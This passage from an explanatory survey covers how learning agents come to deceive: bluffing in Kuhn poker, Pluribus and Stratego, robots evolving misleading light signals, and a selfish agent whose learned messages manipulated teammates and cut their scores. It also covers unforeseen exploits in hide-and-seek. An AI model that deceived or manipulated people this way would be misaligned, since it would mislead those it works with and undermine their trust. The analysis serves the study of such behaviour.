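Baker and colleagues also tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything useful for other tasks. They trained the agents' network further on each of five new tasks and compared it with a network first trained with a curiosity reward and one trained from scratch.

- In two navigation tasks, the agent had to lock a box and return to where it started, or discover the right order in which to lock four boxes. The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than both alternatives.
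- In a construction task, it had to place boxes on marked sites. Again it did slightly better.
- In a counting task, it watched boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right and had to say how many had gone each way. It did slightly worse than the curiosity network.
- In a shelter-building task, it had to surround a cylinder with boxes. It reached the same final score as the network that started from scratch, but learned more slowly.

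The shelter result is the most striking, because these agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues call the differences "not drastic" and suspect that the network had stored its skills in a tangled form that is hard to reuse. They also tested networks saved at each of the six stages. Memory for places improved over the stages, and the stage-six network did 20% better than the stage-one network at returning to its starting point. But the stage-one network, saved before any tool use, handled objects in the new tasks about as well as the later ones.

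The computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one particular niche or to give them the general problem-solving ability of humans and higher animals. The transfer tests mostly suggest that these agents were fitted to a niche. An agent that learned a deceptive trick in one game might likewise fail to use it in another, though nobody tested that here.

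### Had the game run out of strategies?

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because the hiders had locked away what looked like the seekers' only tool. The next strategy took about 270 million more games to appear, more than twice as long as the first four stages together. Anyone who had stopped the run halfway through that gap would have concluded that no new strategies were left to find.

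After stage six, there are better grounds for thinking the sequence has ended. If the hiders lock every box and ramp, the seekers have nothing left to move and can't get into a closed fort. Baker and colleagues describe the set of strategies as "inherently bounded" and think the agents probably won't get past six stages in this arena, though they had been wrong about stage four. Their view matches the expectation of Leibo and colleagues that an autocurriculum stops when a game has few strategies left.

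Changing the rules did produce new strategies. In one variant, the seekers earned points by eating food scattered around the arena, and the hiders lost points whenever the seekers ate. During the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing, while a third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to close the trap. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The limit on novelty therefore came at least partly from the environment rather than the learning method.

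A longer run would now take much less computing time. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game to run at 1.9 million steps a second on one graphics processor. From preliminary tests, they estimated that the 115 billion steps needed for the whole sequence would take about a day and a half, including training. They had not completed a full run, but the estimate suggests that looking for a seventh stage would be practical.

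### Environments with many games

If a single arena runs out of challenges, researchers can generate new arenas and games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) with XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games for up to three players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to see an opponent without being seen. A filter tested possible tasks and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The best agent from each of five generations also joined the pool of other players.

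XLand is only partly an autocurriculum in the strict sense. The other players got stronger as the agents improved, but designers wrote the filter that chose the tasks. The resulting agents coped with games they had never trained on, including hide-and-seek. In one test, an agent had to reach a higher floor in a world with no ramp, a situation that could not arise in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

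Stooke and colleagues then took 13 versions of the final agent, saved at different points in training, and played each against every other at hide-and-seek. For a time the newest versions were always the best hiders, while an early version remained the best seeker against them. Then the seekers improved while the hiders did not, and the lead changed several times. The 13 versions had never trained against one another, and hide-and-seek was not among their training games. The researchers think that the agents had learned the relevant skills in other games. Alternating progress alone is therefore weak evidence of mutual adaptation. The evidence is stronger in OpenAI's experiment, where the two sides trained together and each new tactic countered a particular tactic of the other side.

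Later systems went further in choosing tasks automatically. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, expanded XLand to more than 10^40 possible tasks, some with hidden rules about what happens when two objects meet. Their agent could work out an unfamiliar task within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which chooses the environment and the opponent as a pair, because the hardest pair may not include the environment or the opponent that is hardest on average. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, had an AI model watch videos of a team playing a StarCraft combat game and recommend what the team should practise next. In one case the team had lost every game, but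 the model recommended more of the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

These projects measured general ability, not honesty. In XLand, each player sees its own goal but not the others' goals, so an agent could sometimes gain by misleading another about its own goal. Stooke and colleagues found that agents increasingly avoided conflict and cooperated with copies of themselves, but these results don't show whether any agent gave a false impression of its goal.

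### Unforeseen strategies and deceptive ones

Hiding in a fort does not meet the functional definition of deception, under which a deceptive behaviour persists because someone holds a false belief. A fort works by blocking the seekers' view, and it would work just as well if they knew exactly who was inside. A decoy would meet the definition. If the hiders built an empty fort at one end of the arena and hid at the other, the empty fort would help them only as long as the seekers believed it was the real one. Baker and colleagues report no behaviour of this kind.

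A hider that hides behind a wall might still count as deceptive under the broader definition, which includes keeping someone ignorant. The reward would then explain the deception, because the designers rewarded hiders for staying out of sight, and co-adaptation would explain only why the hiders became so good at it.

Box surfing isn't deceptive either. The hiders acted as though locking the ramps had made them safe, but the seekers had done nothing to give them that false impression. Surfing would also work against hiders who expected it, if they had left a box unlocked. The trap in the food game controls the seekers by physical force, regardless of what they believe or want, so it isn't manipulation in the sense used here.

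The designers wrongly believed that the seekers had run out of options, but the agents did not interact with the designers and earned no reward from their mistake. Other exploits also surprised the designers. According to OpenAI's captions, reproduced by Packt Hub, some hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, before the researchers penalised leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

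The experiment is good evidence that co-adapting agents can find strategies their designers missed, which matters for safety because designers can't guard against a strategy they haven't thought of. It is not evidence that such agents tend to deceive, because a strategy can be unforeseen without giving another agent false beliefs. Box surfing, for example, surprised everyone but didn't mislead any agent. A strategy can also be deceptive without being unforeseen, as with a bluff in poker, which is entirely predictable.

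Hammond and colleagues suggest that competition could favour dishonesty when agents' objectives are fundamentally opposed. The hide-and-seek results count slightly against a simple version of that idea. Hiders and seekers have directly opposed objectives, yet over hundreds of millions of games, the reported strategies all worked by moving and locking objects rather than by deception. One plausible reason is that a closed fort protects the hiders whatever the seekers believe, so a decoy would add little. An arena with too few boxes to close a fort would be a better test, because the hiders' safety would then depend on where the seekers looked.

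## Poker and Stratego: learning to bluff

In hide-and-seek, agents could win without fooling anyone, but a weak poker hand often wins only if the opponent thinks it is strong. A bluff is a bet on a hand that is probably not the best, made in the hope that an opponent with a better hand will fold. Programs can learn to bluff by playing against themselves, without examples to copy. Kuhn poker, a three-card game that Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is simple enough to show why programs learn to bluff and how often a player should do it.

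### Kuhn poker

The deck contains a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one more chip.

- After a bet, the second player can fold and lose the chip already in the pot, or call by matching the bet. If it calls, the higher card wins.
- After a check, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins. Or it can bet one chip, and the first player must then fold or call.

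A player therefore wins or loses two chips if someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

Some decisions are easy. A player facing a bet should always call with a king and fold with a jack. After a check, the second player should bet with a king, because an opponent holding a queen might call. With a queen, the second player should check, because the opponent would call with a king and fold with a jack, so a bet could only lose extra chips. The harder decisions are whether the second player should bluff with a jack after a check, and whether a first player holding the queen should call when the second player bets.

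Let b be the probability that the second player bets a jack after a check. Suppose the first player holds the queen, checks and then faces a bet. The second player was equally likely to have the jack or the king. It always bets the king and bets the jack with probability b, so bluffs make up b/(1 + b) of these bets. Folding costs the first player 1. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of

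(2b − 2)/(1 + b)

This equals −1 when b = 1/3. Bluffs are then a quarter of the bets that the first player faces when holding the queen. Calling earns 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding, so the first player is indifferent.

The second player has to bluff at this rate because any other rate would give one of the players a reason to change strategy. This is easiest to see if the first player always checks at the start, as it does in one of its equilibrium strategies. When the second player holds the jack, the first player is then equally likely to hold the queen or the king.

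If b is below 1/3, the first player does better by always folding a queen. A bluff then wins 1 against a queen and loses 2 against a king, an average of −1/2. Checking a jack always loses 1, so the second player should bluff more. If b is above 1/3, the first player does better by always calling with a queen. Every bluff then loses 2, so the second player should stop bluffing. Only b = 1/3 avoids both problems.

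The same method shows how often a player holding the queen should call. If that player calls with probability c, a bluff earns −1/2 − 3c/2 on average. When c = 1/3, this equals the −1 from checking.

The six possible deals are equally likely, and at these rates they turn out as follows.

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens after the first player checks | First player's average result |
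|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | The second player checks | −1 |
| Jack | King | The second player bets and the first folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | The second player bluffs one time in three, and the first calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | The second player bets, and the first calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | The second player bluffs one time in three, and the first always calls | +4/3 |
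| King | Queen | The second player checks | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3. Dividing by six gives the value of the game, a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player. Acting first is a disadvantage because the second player sees the first player's action before choosing.

The first player has other equilibrium strategies, in which it bets its jack up to a third of the time and its king three times as often. All its equilibrium strategies have the same value, so it doesn't need to bluff, although the second player does.

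### An arms race over one card

Suppose now that the two players adapt in turn. To keep things simple, the first player still always checks at the start, and only b and c can change. The second player's average winnings per hand are then

(b + c − 3bc)/6

The table starts with a second player who never bluffs and a first player who always calls with the queen. At each step, one player switches to its best response.

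| Who has just adapted | Second player bluffs with the jack | First player calls with the queen | Second player's average per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Never | Always | +1/6 |
| First player | Never | Never | 0 |
| Second player | Always | Never | +1/6 |
| First player | Always | Always | −1/6 |
| Second player | Never | Always | +1/6 |

The last row is the same as the first, so the players can go round this loop forever, as in rock-paper-scissors.

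A player who never bluffs profits from its bets only against opponents who haven't adapted. Once the first player learns that the second bets only with a king, it folds its queens, and the second player's advantage disappears. If the first player also starts betting its kings at the beginning of the hand, it can turn its usual loss of 1/18 a hand into a gain of 1/18, until the second player responds. Always bluffing works against a player who folds too much but loses heavily to one who calls. A first player who always calls, however, loses 1/6 a hand to an opponent who never bluffs, three times its loss at equilibrium.

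As the players adapt to each other, they therefore push the bluffing rate both up and down. A player holding the jack gains by bluffing more often as long as an opponent with the queen calls less than a third of the time. If the jack is bluffed more than a third of the time, the opponent gains by calling more often. When both rates are one third, neither player can gain by changing.

At equilibrium, a single bluff with a jack loses 1 on average, the same as checking it. The second player benefits from bluffing because it leads the first player to call sometimes with a queen, and the second player wins more from those calls when it holds the king. If the second player stopped bluffing, it would lose nothing until the first player noticed and stopped calling.

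### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve with a table like the ones above. The successful programs used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a self-play method that keeps a running total of how much better each option would have done. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) describes a version that works roughly as follows.

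1. The program plays all sides of the game, choosing its actions at random to begin with.
2. After simulating a hand, it reviews one player's decisions and works out what the other available actions would have earned. It can do this because it knows the strategies of all the players.
3. For each action, it takes what that action would have earned, subtracts what the current strategy earned on average, and adds the difference to a running total. This total is the action's regret.
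4. It makes actions with higher regret more likely, then repeats the process for another player.

For example, suppose the second player in Kuhn poker bets with a jack half the time after a check, and an opponent holding the queen calls half the time. Betting would lose 1.25 on average and checking would lose 1, so the current mix loses 1.125. The regret for checking goes up by 0.125 and the regret for betting goes down by 0.125, so the program will bluff less next time. If its opponent later starts folding too often, the regret for betting will rise again.

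In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies that CFR has played approaches an equilibrium. The latest strategy may still swing between too much bluffing and too little. In 2015, the University of Alberta's program Cepheus used this kind of method to come very close to equilibrium in limit hold'em, a simpler game with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. (A big blind is a compulsory opening bet, and poker researchers measure winnings in big blinds.)

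In Kuhn poker, a program that starts by playing at random bets its jack half the time, which is more than the equilibrium rate, so training makes bluffing less common. Its early bets with weak cards are random, but after training it still makes some of them because opponents sometimes fold.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the game. It beat each of them and won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand overall. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports a total lead of $1,766,250 in chips.

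Libratus used no human games, so nobody had shown it examples of bluffing. It first solved a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and included only some bet sizes. During play, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the later betting rounds.

The professionals looked for weaknesses by trying unusual bet sizes. Each night, Libratus found the gaps in its strategy where they had bet most often, and calculated better responses to some of those bet sizes. It mostly didn't try to exploit the professionals' mistakes, because doing so would have created new weaknesses in its own strategy. For example, removing rarely used actions from its basic strategy improved its score against an older poker program that didn't adapt, but Brown and Sandholm point out that this also made Libratus more predictable and easier to exploit. Occasional bluffs can likewise seem to waste chips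 until the opponent starts to adapt.

Pluribus extended these methods to six-player poker in 2019. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus also learned without human data, and that computing its basic strategy would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. They tested it in two formats.

| Format | Hands | Pluribus's average winnings (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard error |
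|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

The exact margins are uncertain, but both results were statistically significant. The five copies did not know who their opponents were or adapt to them, so they could not deliberately gang up on the human.

Pluribus balances its bluffs against its strong bets. If it bet only when it held the best possible hand, its opponents would learn to fold every time. Bluffing all the time would also be too predictable and would probably lose a lot of money, according to Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus. Before acting, Pluribus therefore works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then follows that strategy for the cards it actually has.

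Pluribus also accounts for opponents who adapt. When it looks ahead, it allows each player to switch between four strategies for the rest of the hand: its basic strategy and three variants that fold, call or raise more often. A strategy that bluffs too much does badly against the variant that calls more.

Carnegie Mellon University published a video of Pluribus making what the caption calls a "massive bluff" against professionals, and winning. One video can't show whether Pluribus bluffed at the right rate. Its steady results over 12 days of play are more informative. Pluribus used a fixed strategy, and the professionals could track how each player behaved because aliases stayed the same throughout, yet they didn't find a weakness they could reliably exploit. Brown and Sandholm note that people did learn to beat the early StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs with practice, perhaps because their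 methods don't guarantee an equilibrium. There is no such guarantee in six-player poker either, so the evidence that Pluribus was hard to exploit comes only from these matches.

### DeepNash and Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where enemy pieces are, but they learn what a piece is only when it fights. A high-ranking piece usually beats a lower one, but the weak Spy can capture the top-ranked piece, the 10, if the Spy attacks first. The game has about 10^535 possible positions and continuations, 10^175 times as many as Go. Games can last for hundreds of moves and, unlike poker hands, don't divide neatly into small parts that a program can solve separately.

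DeepMind (2022) trained its Stratego program, DeepNash, entirely through self-play. To prevent the strategies from cycling, the training method penalised DeepNash for moving too far from a reference strategy, then replaced the reference with the improved strategy and repeated. DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against other programs and 84% against expert human players on the Gravon games platform, where it reached the all-time top three.

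In one game against a human expert, DeepNash used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an 8. The Scout's identity was still hidden, and the expert concluded it was probably a 10. He tried to lure it into an ambush by his Spy, but the Spy lost to the Scout. DeepNash had risked a minor piece and removed the one piece that could threaten its own 10. It also varied its starting positions, so opponents couldn't learn where to expect its important pieces.

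The chase is a clearer case of deception than anything the sources on AlphaStar describe, because the expert acted on a specific false belief and so lost an important piece. But it is only one game, and the developers chose it. Researchers would need to compare how often DeepNash chased strong pieces with a weak piece and how often with a strong one to find out whether it bluffed at a rate that opponents couldn't exploit.

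### Stronger and cheaper programs

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, introduced Ataraxos, a much stronger Stratego program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, according to the Ataraxos team's archive of the match. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy was fixed, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

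Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) attributes its advantage largely to a second neural network, which estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) says that this network bases its estimates on how the pieces have moved, and that DeepNash trained on about 34 times as many games as Ataraxos. A bluff like the Scout's exploits this kind of inference. Learning to read an opponent's moves is therefore a defence against bluffing, and self-play rewards detecting bluffs as well as making them.

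Programs can also master games with hidden information without an elaborate game-theoretic method. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used ordinary self-play to train a program for an online strategy game in which players can't see the whole map, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This shows that developers can now train superhuman players with little hardware for games where bluffing may help, though the scores don't measure how much this program bluffed. MIT EECS's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes research in which general-purpose training methods sometimes did better than specialised ones in two-player games with hidden information.

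### Does a bluff mislead anyone?

A bluff in Kuhn poker changes the other player's beliefs, unlike a defence in the earlier war game. A first player who holds the queen initially thinks there is a 50% chance the opponent has the king. After the opponent bets, that chance rises to 75%. If the opponent is bluffing with the jack, the bet moves the first player's belief further from the truth.

On average, though, the first player is not misled. It correctly expects a quarter of the bets it faces to be bluffs, and it knows that a check means a jack, because a king would have bet. It can't tell which bets are bluffs, but it has already chosen its best response to how often they occur.

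Bluffs still meet the functional definition of deception, because they sometimes cause a player to fold the better card, and self-play would eliminate them if nobody ever folded. A bluff also meets the causal-game definition when it makes the first player fold a queen to a jack. The first player acts as it would have if it had seen a king in the opponent's hand, and it would have called if it had seen the jack.

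People disagree about whether this kind of deception matters for safety. Park, Goldstein and colleagues include Pluribus's bluffing among their examples of AI systems that learned to deceive. One can object that poker players have agreed to a game in which a bet is not an assurance about the bettor's cards. This resembles Carson's point about hardened negotiators. Pluribus also had no way to mislead anyone outside the game, and nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so. Its bluffs are therefore weak evidence that it, or any other program, would be dishonest where people expect honesty.

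These programs learned to bluff without being taught, given only a reward for winning, hidden information and opponents that could adapt. Many activities outside games have the same features. Brown and Sandholm list negotiation, cybersecurity and military uses among the settings where information is hidden, and say that most of their techniques do not depend on poker. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the Stratego system could someday help people make strategic decisions when some information is hidden.

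The objection about consent is convincing for poker, but it depends on the other side knowing that bluffs are allowed and being able to adapt to them. In Kuhn poker, if the first player always folds the queen and never adapts, the second player's best strategy is to bluff with every jack, and it earns three times as much as at equilibrium. The professionals who played Libratus had 120,000 hands to learn how it bet, but someone who buys a house once a decade has far less chance to learn how often a seller's software bluffs.

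## Robots and simulated agents that learn to send misleading signals

Deception matters more when agents have a channel they could use to inform one another than it does in poker. Robots with coloured lights and simulated agents with a message channel have both learned to send misleading signals, although no rule specified what to signal and they were rewarded only for finding food, covering ground or reaching a goal.

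### Robots that compete for food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues placed ten robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources gave off the same red light, which the robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving up close and sensing the colour of the paper underneath. Each robot could also light up a blue ring around its body, which other robots could see with their cameras.

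Every twentieth of a second during each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. It lost no points for lighting its ring. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. It had ten inputs: one for food, one for poison, and eight for the amounts of red and blue light in each of four directions. Its three outputs set the speeds of the robot's two tracks and switched the blue light on or off. The robot's genome specified the strengths of the 30 connections between inputs and outputs.

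The researchers simulated 100 colonies of robots, starting with random genomes. In each of 500 generations, they chose a fifth of the robots as parents and mixed and mutated the parents' genomes. The robots did not learn during a trial. Each genome determined both how a robot used its own light and how it reacted to other robots' lights, so signalling and responding could adapt to each other, much as in self-play. When the researchers loaded an evolved genome into real robots, the robots behaved like the simulated ones.

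Floreano and colleagues compared colonies of clones with colonies of unrelated robots. They also compared selecting the best individual robots as parents with selecting robots from the best colonies. They ran each combination 20 times, then ran each one again with the blue lights disabled.

| Colony members | Parents | Signals that evolved | Foraging compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
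| Clones | From the best colonies | Light near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Light near the food or, less consistently, near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | From the best colonies | Light near the food or, less consistently, near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Light away from the food | Worse |

When colonies of clones competed against other colonies, the robots responded appropriately to each other's signals. They approached blue light in all 12 runs where it marked food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Colonies that marked food scored higher on average (260 against 197). But no colony that marked poison switched to marking food during the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have disrupted communication.

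Unrelated robots that competed as individuals tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs the robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved because early robots flashed at random and gathered at the food, so following blue light helped robots find it. Once most robots followed the light, a robot could reduce competition at the food by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which suggests that the robots were slowly adapting to the misleading signals.

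### Why the robots never hid the food completely

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots competing as individuals. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of the food. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from brightest to dimmest, then recorded how often the food lay in each rank. If these shares are p1 to p4, the information in the light is

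I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + p3 ln p3 + p4 ln p4)

This is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any rank, and 1 if it is always in the same one.

When the researchers made the robots flash at random, the light gave more information about the food's location as the robots got better at finding food, and they became attracted to blue light. When the robots' use of the light could evolve, this information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would get about that much if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others equally often. The information then fell sharply until generation 46, as robots learned to keep their lights off near the food. But it never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light through generation 500.

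Mitri and colleagues explain this by feedback between senders and receivers. While light is a good guide to food, other robots follow it closely, so a robot that lights up while feeding attracts rivals, and selection strongly favours staying dark. As more robots stay dark, light becomes a less useful guide and the others follow it less. A robot that still lights up near food then loses very little, and new mutations restore some signalling as fast as selection removes it. The direct evidence for this feedback is modest. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots followed light more, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of 20 runs.

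Crowding also helps to keep the light informative. Suppose eight robots are at the food, each lit 12% of the time, while the other two wander the arena, each lit half the time. On average, about one light is on in each group, but the food area covers only 2.4% of the arena, so it is still much brighter than anywhere else. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold, the robots lit up less often near food, but the light was no less informative because more of them were gathered there.

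The robots also behaved very differently from one another, which an average level of honesty can hide. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light.

*The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* describes a similar result in a model of plants that can detect when a neighbour is under attack. Hiding signs of an attack can benefit a plant when neighbours are unrelated and compete locally, but hiding them completely often doesn't. In nature, suppressing every sign may be too demanding or impossible.

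Lighting up away from the food sends followers the wrong way, so it is closer to deception than staying dark at the food, which only conceals it. This holds only if the behavior persists because followers respond to it. A later experiment tested something close to this condition by making robots blind to blue light.

### What keeps a signal honest

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2010), Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested groups of eight robots with a food source that had room for six. They varied relatedness, defined as the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender, across five levels from 0 to 1. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated the food and the better they foraged.

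Biologists call the explanation kin selection. A robot that attracts others to the food may lose its place, but if the others are its clones, they pass on the same genome. Helping them can therefore spread the genes for honest signalling even when it hurts the robot that signals.

When the robots could not see blue light, relatedness no longer affected how well they foraged. Among unrelated robots, light was a more reliable guide to food when none of them could see it. Robots that could see it also foraged worse than those that couldn't. Unrelated robots therefore evolved unreliable signals only when other robots could respond to them, as the functional definition requires. However, the comparison doesn't distinguish between lighting up away from food and staying dark near it.

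Groups that lit up more often foraged better when the robots were clones, but worse when they were unrelated. Researchers therefore can't tell whether agents are communicating honestly just by counting their messages.

In another version of the experiment, a robot lost 0.04 points each time it lit up. The link between relatedness and signal reliability remained much the same. This does not necessarily contradict the well-known theory that penalties for signaling keep signals honest, because the theory requires a particular kind of penalty.

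The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals such as a peacock's tail are believable because they are a handicap. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) turned the idea into a mathematical model. Males differ in a quality that females can't see, and females infer it from how much each male chooses to advertise. Grafen showed that if such a system is stable and better males advertise more, three things must be true.

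- Females infer quality correctly. If they were regularly wrong, they would do better with a different rule.
- Advertising is costly. Otherwise, every male could gain by advertising a little more.
- It costs worse males more, relative to what they gain from it. Otherwise, they would copy better males.

In Grafen's example, a male's quality q is his initial chance of survival. Advertising at level a reduces it to q^a, where a is at least 1. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to p^r, where p is the quality that females attribute to him and r measures how choosy they are. With r = 3 and a worst male of quality 0.2, the equilibrium level of advertising is

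a = 1 − 3 ln(ln q / ln 0.2)

The table uses this formula to compare an honest male of quality 0.5 with one who advertises as if his quality were 0.8.

| True quality | Quality he advertises | Advertising level | Chance of survival | Relative number of mates if he survives | Average number of mates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.7% | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.8% | 0.512 | 0.004 |
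| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 21.3% | 0.512 | 0.109 |

The bluff would quadruple the weaker male's mates if he survived, but it makes survival so unlikely that on average he gets less than half as many as he would without bluffing. The better male can make the same display without such a loss.

Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that biologists have misread Grafen's model. Zahavi thought that signals were reliable because they were wasteful, but the males in Grafen's model signal only as much as benefits them. Later models also showed that costs to honest signallers are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, emphasise the potential cost of cheating, which can keep signals honest even when honest senders incur little cost.

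Mitri and colleagues penalized a robot equally for lighting up at the food, which was an honest signal, and for lighting up elsewhere, which was misleading. The penalty therefore did not favor honest signaling among unrelated robots.

When interests conflict and lying carries little penalty, receivers can still protect themselves by no longer responding. *Communication and Common Interest* points out that frequent lying makes listening pointless, and that there is no reason to signal once nobody listens. Some deception can persist short of that point. A monkey that ignores a real alarm call may die, while one that responds to a false alarm loses only a little time or food. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* explains that high rates of false signals can be stable when ignoring a real signal is so much more harmful than responding to a false one.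 *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* makes the related point that stable signals need to be honest only on average.

These ideas partly reconcile Zahavi with Dawkins and Krebs, who stressed that animals manipulate one another. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* describes how an arms race between manipulation and "sales resistance" could end in honest signals.

### One selfish agent in a cooperative team

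In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a 2020 robotics conference, Blumenkamp and Prorok gave their agents a much richer channel than a robot's light, which can only be on or off. Hammond and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of manipulation when they warn about co-adaptation.

In the main task, six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, of which 40% are blocked. An agent earns a point when it enters a cell that no agent has visited. Each agent sees only its surroundings and keeps track only of where it has been, so it needs messages to find out which areas the others have covered. At every step, a neural network turns what the agent sees into a list of numbers, which the agent sends to those within range, and they pass information on to others. The agents learn what the numbers mean through training.

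In another task, split coverage, six agents start in the left half of a grid and earn points only for exploring the right half. In the last, path planning, 16 agents must reach assigned goals in a small warehouse. Two agents can't occupy the same cell, and an agent earns a point for each step it spends at its goal.

The experiment had three stages.

1. A team of agents trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards.
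2. An agent that cared only about its own reward replaced one member. It trained while the other agents' policies stayed fixed.
3. The rest of the team resumed training with the selfish agent present.

In the second stage, the selfish agent adjusted its network in the direction

E[ Σ_j ∇ log π_j(a_j) × A ]

Here E is the average over many situations, π_j(a_j) is the probability that agent j takes the action it took, and A is how much better the selfish agent did than expected. ∇ gives the change in the selfish agent's network that makes the action more likely. The sum covers every agent because the selfish agent's messages affect what the others do. If a teammate's left turn benefits the selfish agent, the rule changes the selfish agent's messages so that the teammate turns left more often in such situations.

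The agent's training rule directly favoured influencing the others, although nobody told it to send false messages. The training program could also calculate exactly how a small change in a message would affect the other agents' choices. Agents dealing with unfamiliar systems would usually have to discover these effects by trial and error, so the experiment made manipulation unusually easy to learn.

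The table gives average scores over 100 test runs. Team scores are per agent.

| Task | Agent | Before the selfish agent joined | Team fixed, selfish agent silent | Team fixed, selfish agent sends messages | After the team re-adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team member | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team member | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
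| Split coverage | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team member | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

With the team fixed, sending messages raised the selfish agent's score by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning.

In the two coverage tasks, the messages mostly moved points from the team to the selfish agent. In split coverage, the six agents together scored about 265 with or without the messages. In path planning, however, the selfish agent gained about 20 points while its 15 teammates lost about 287 in total, presumably because misled agents got in one another's way. The selfish agent caused this loss even though it was not rewarded for hurting anyone.

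### Were the messages false?

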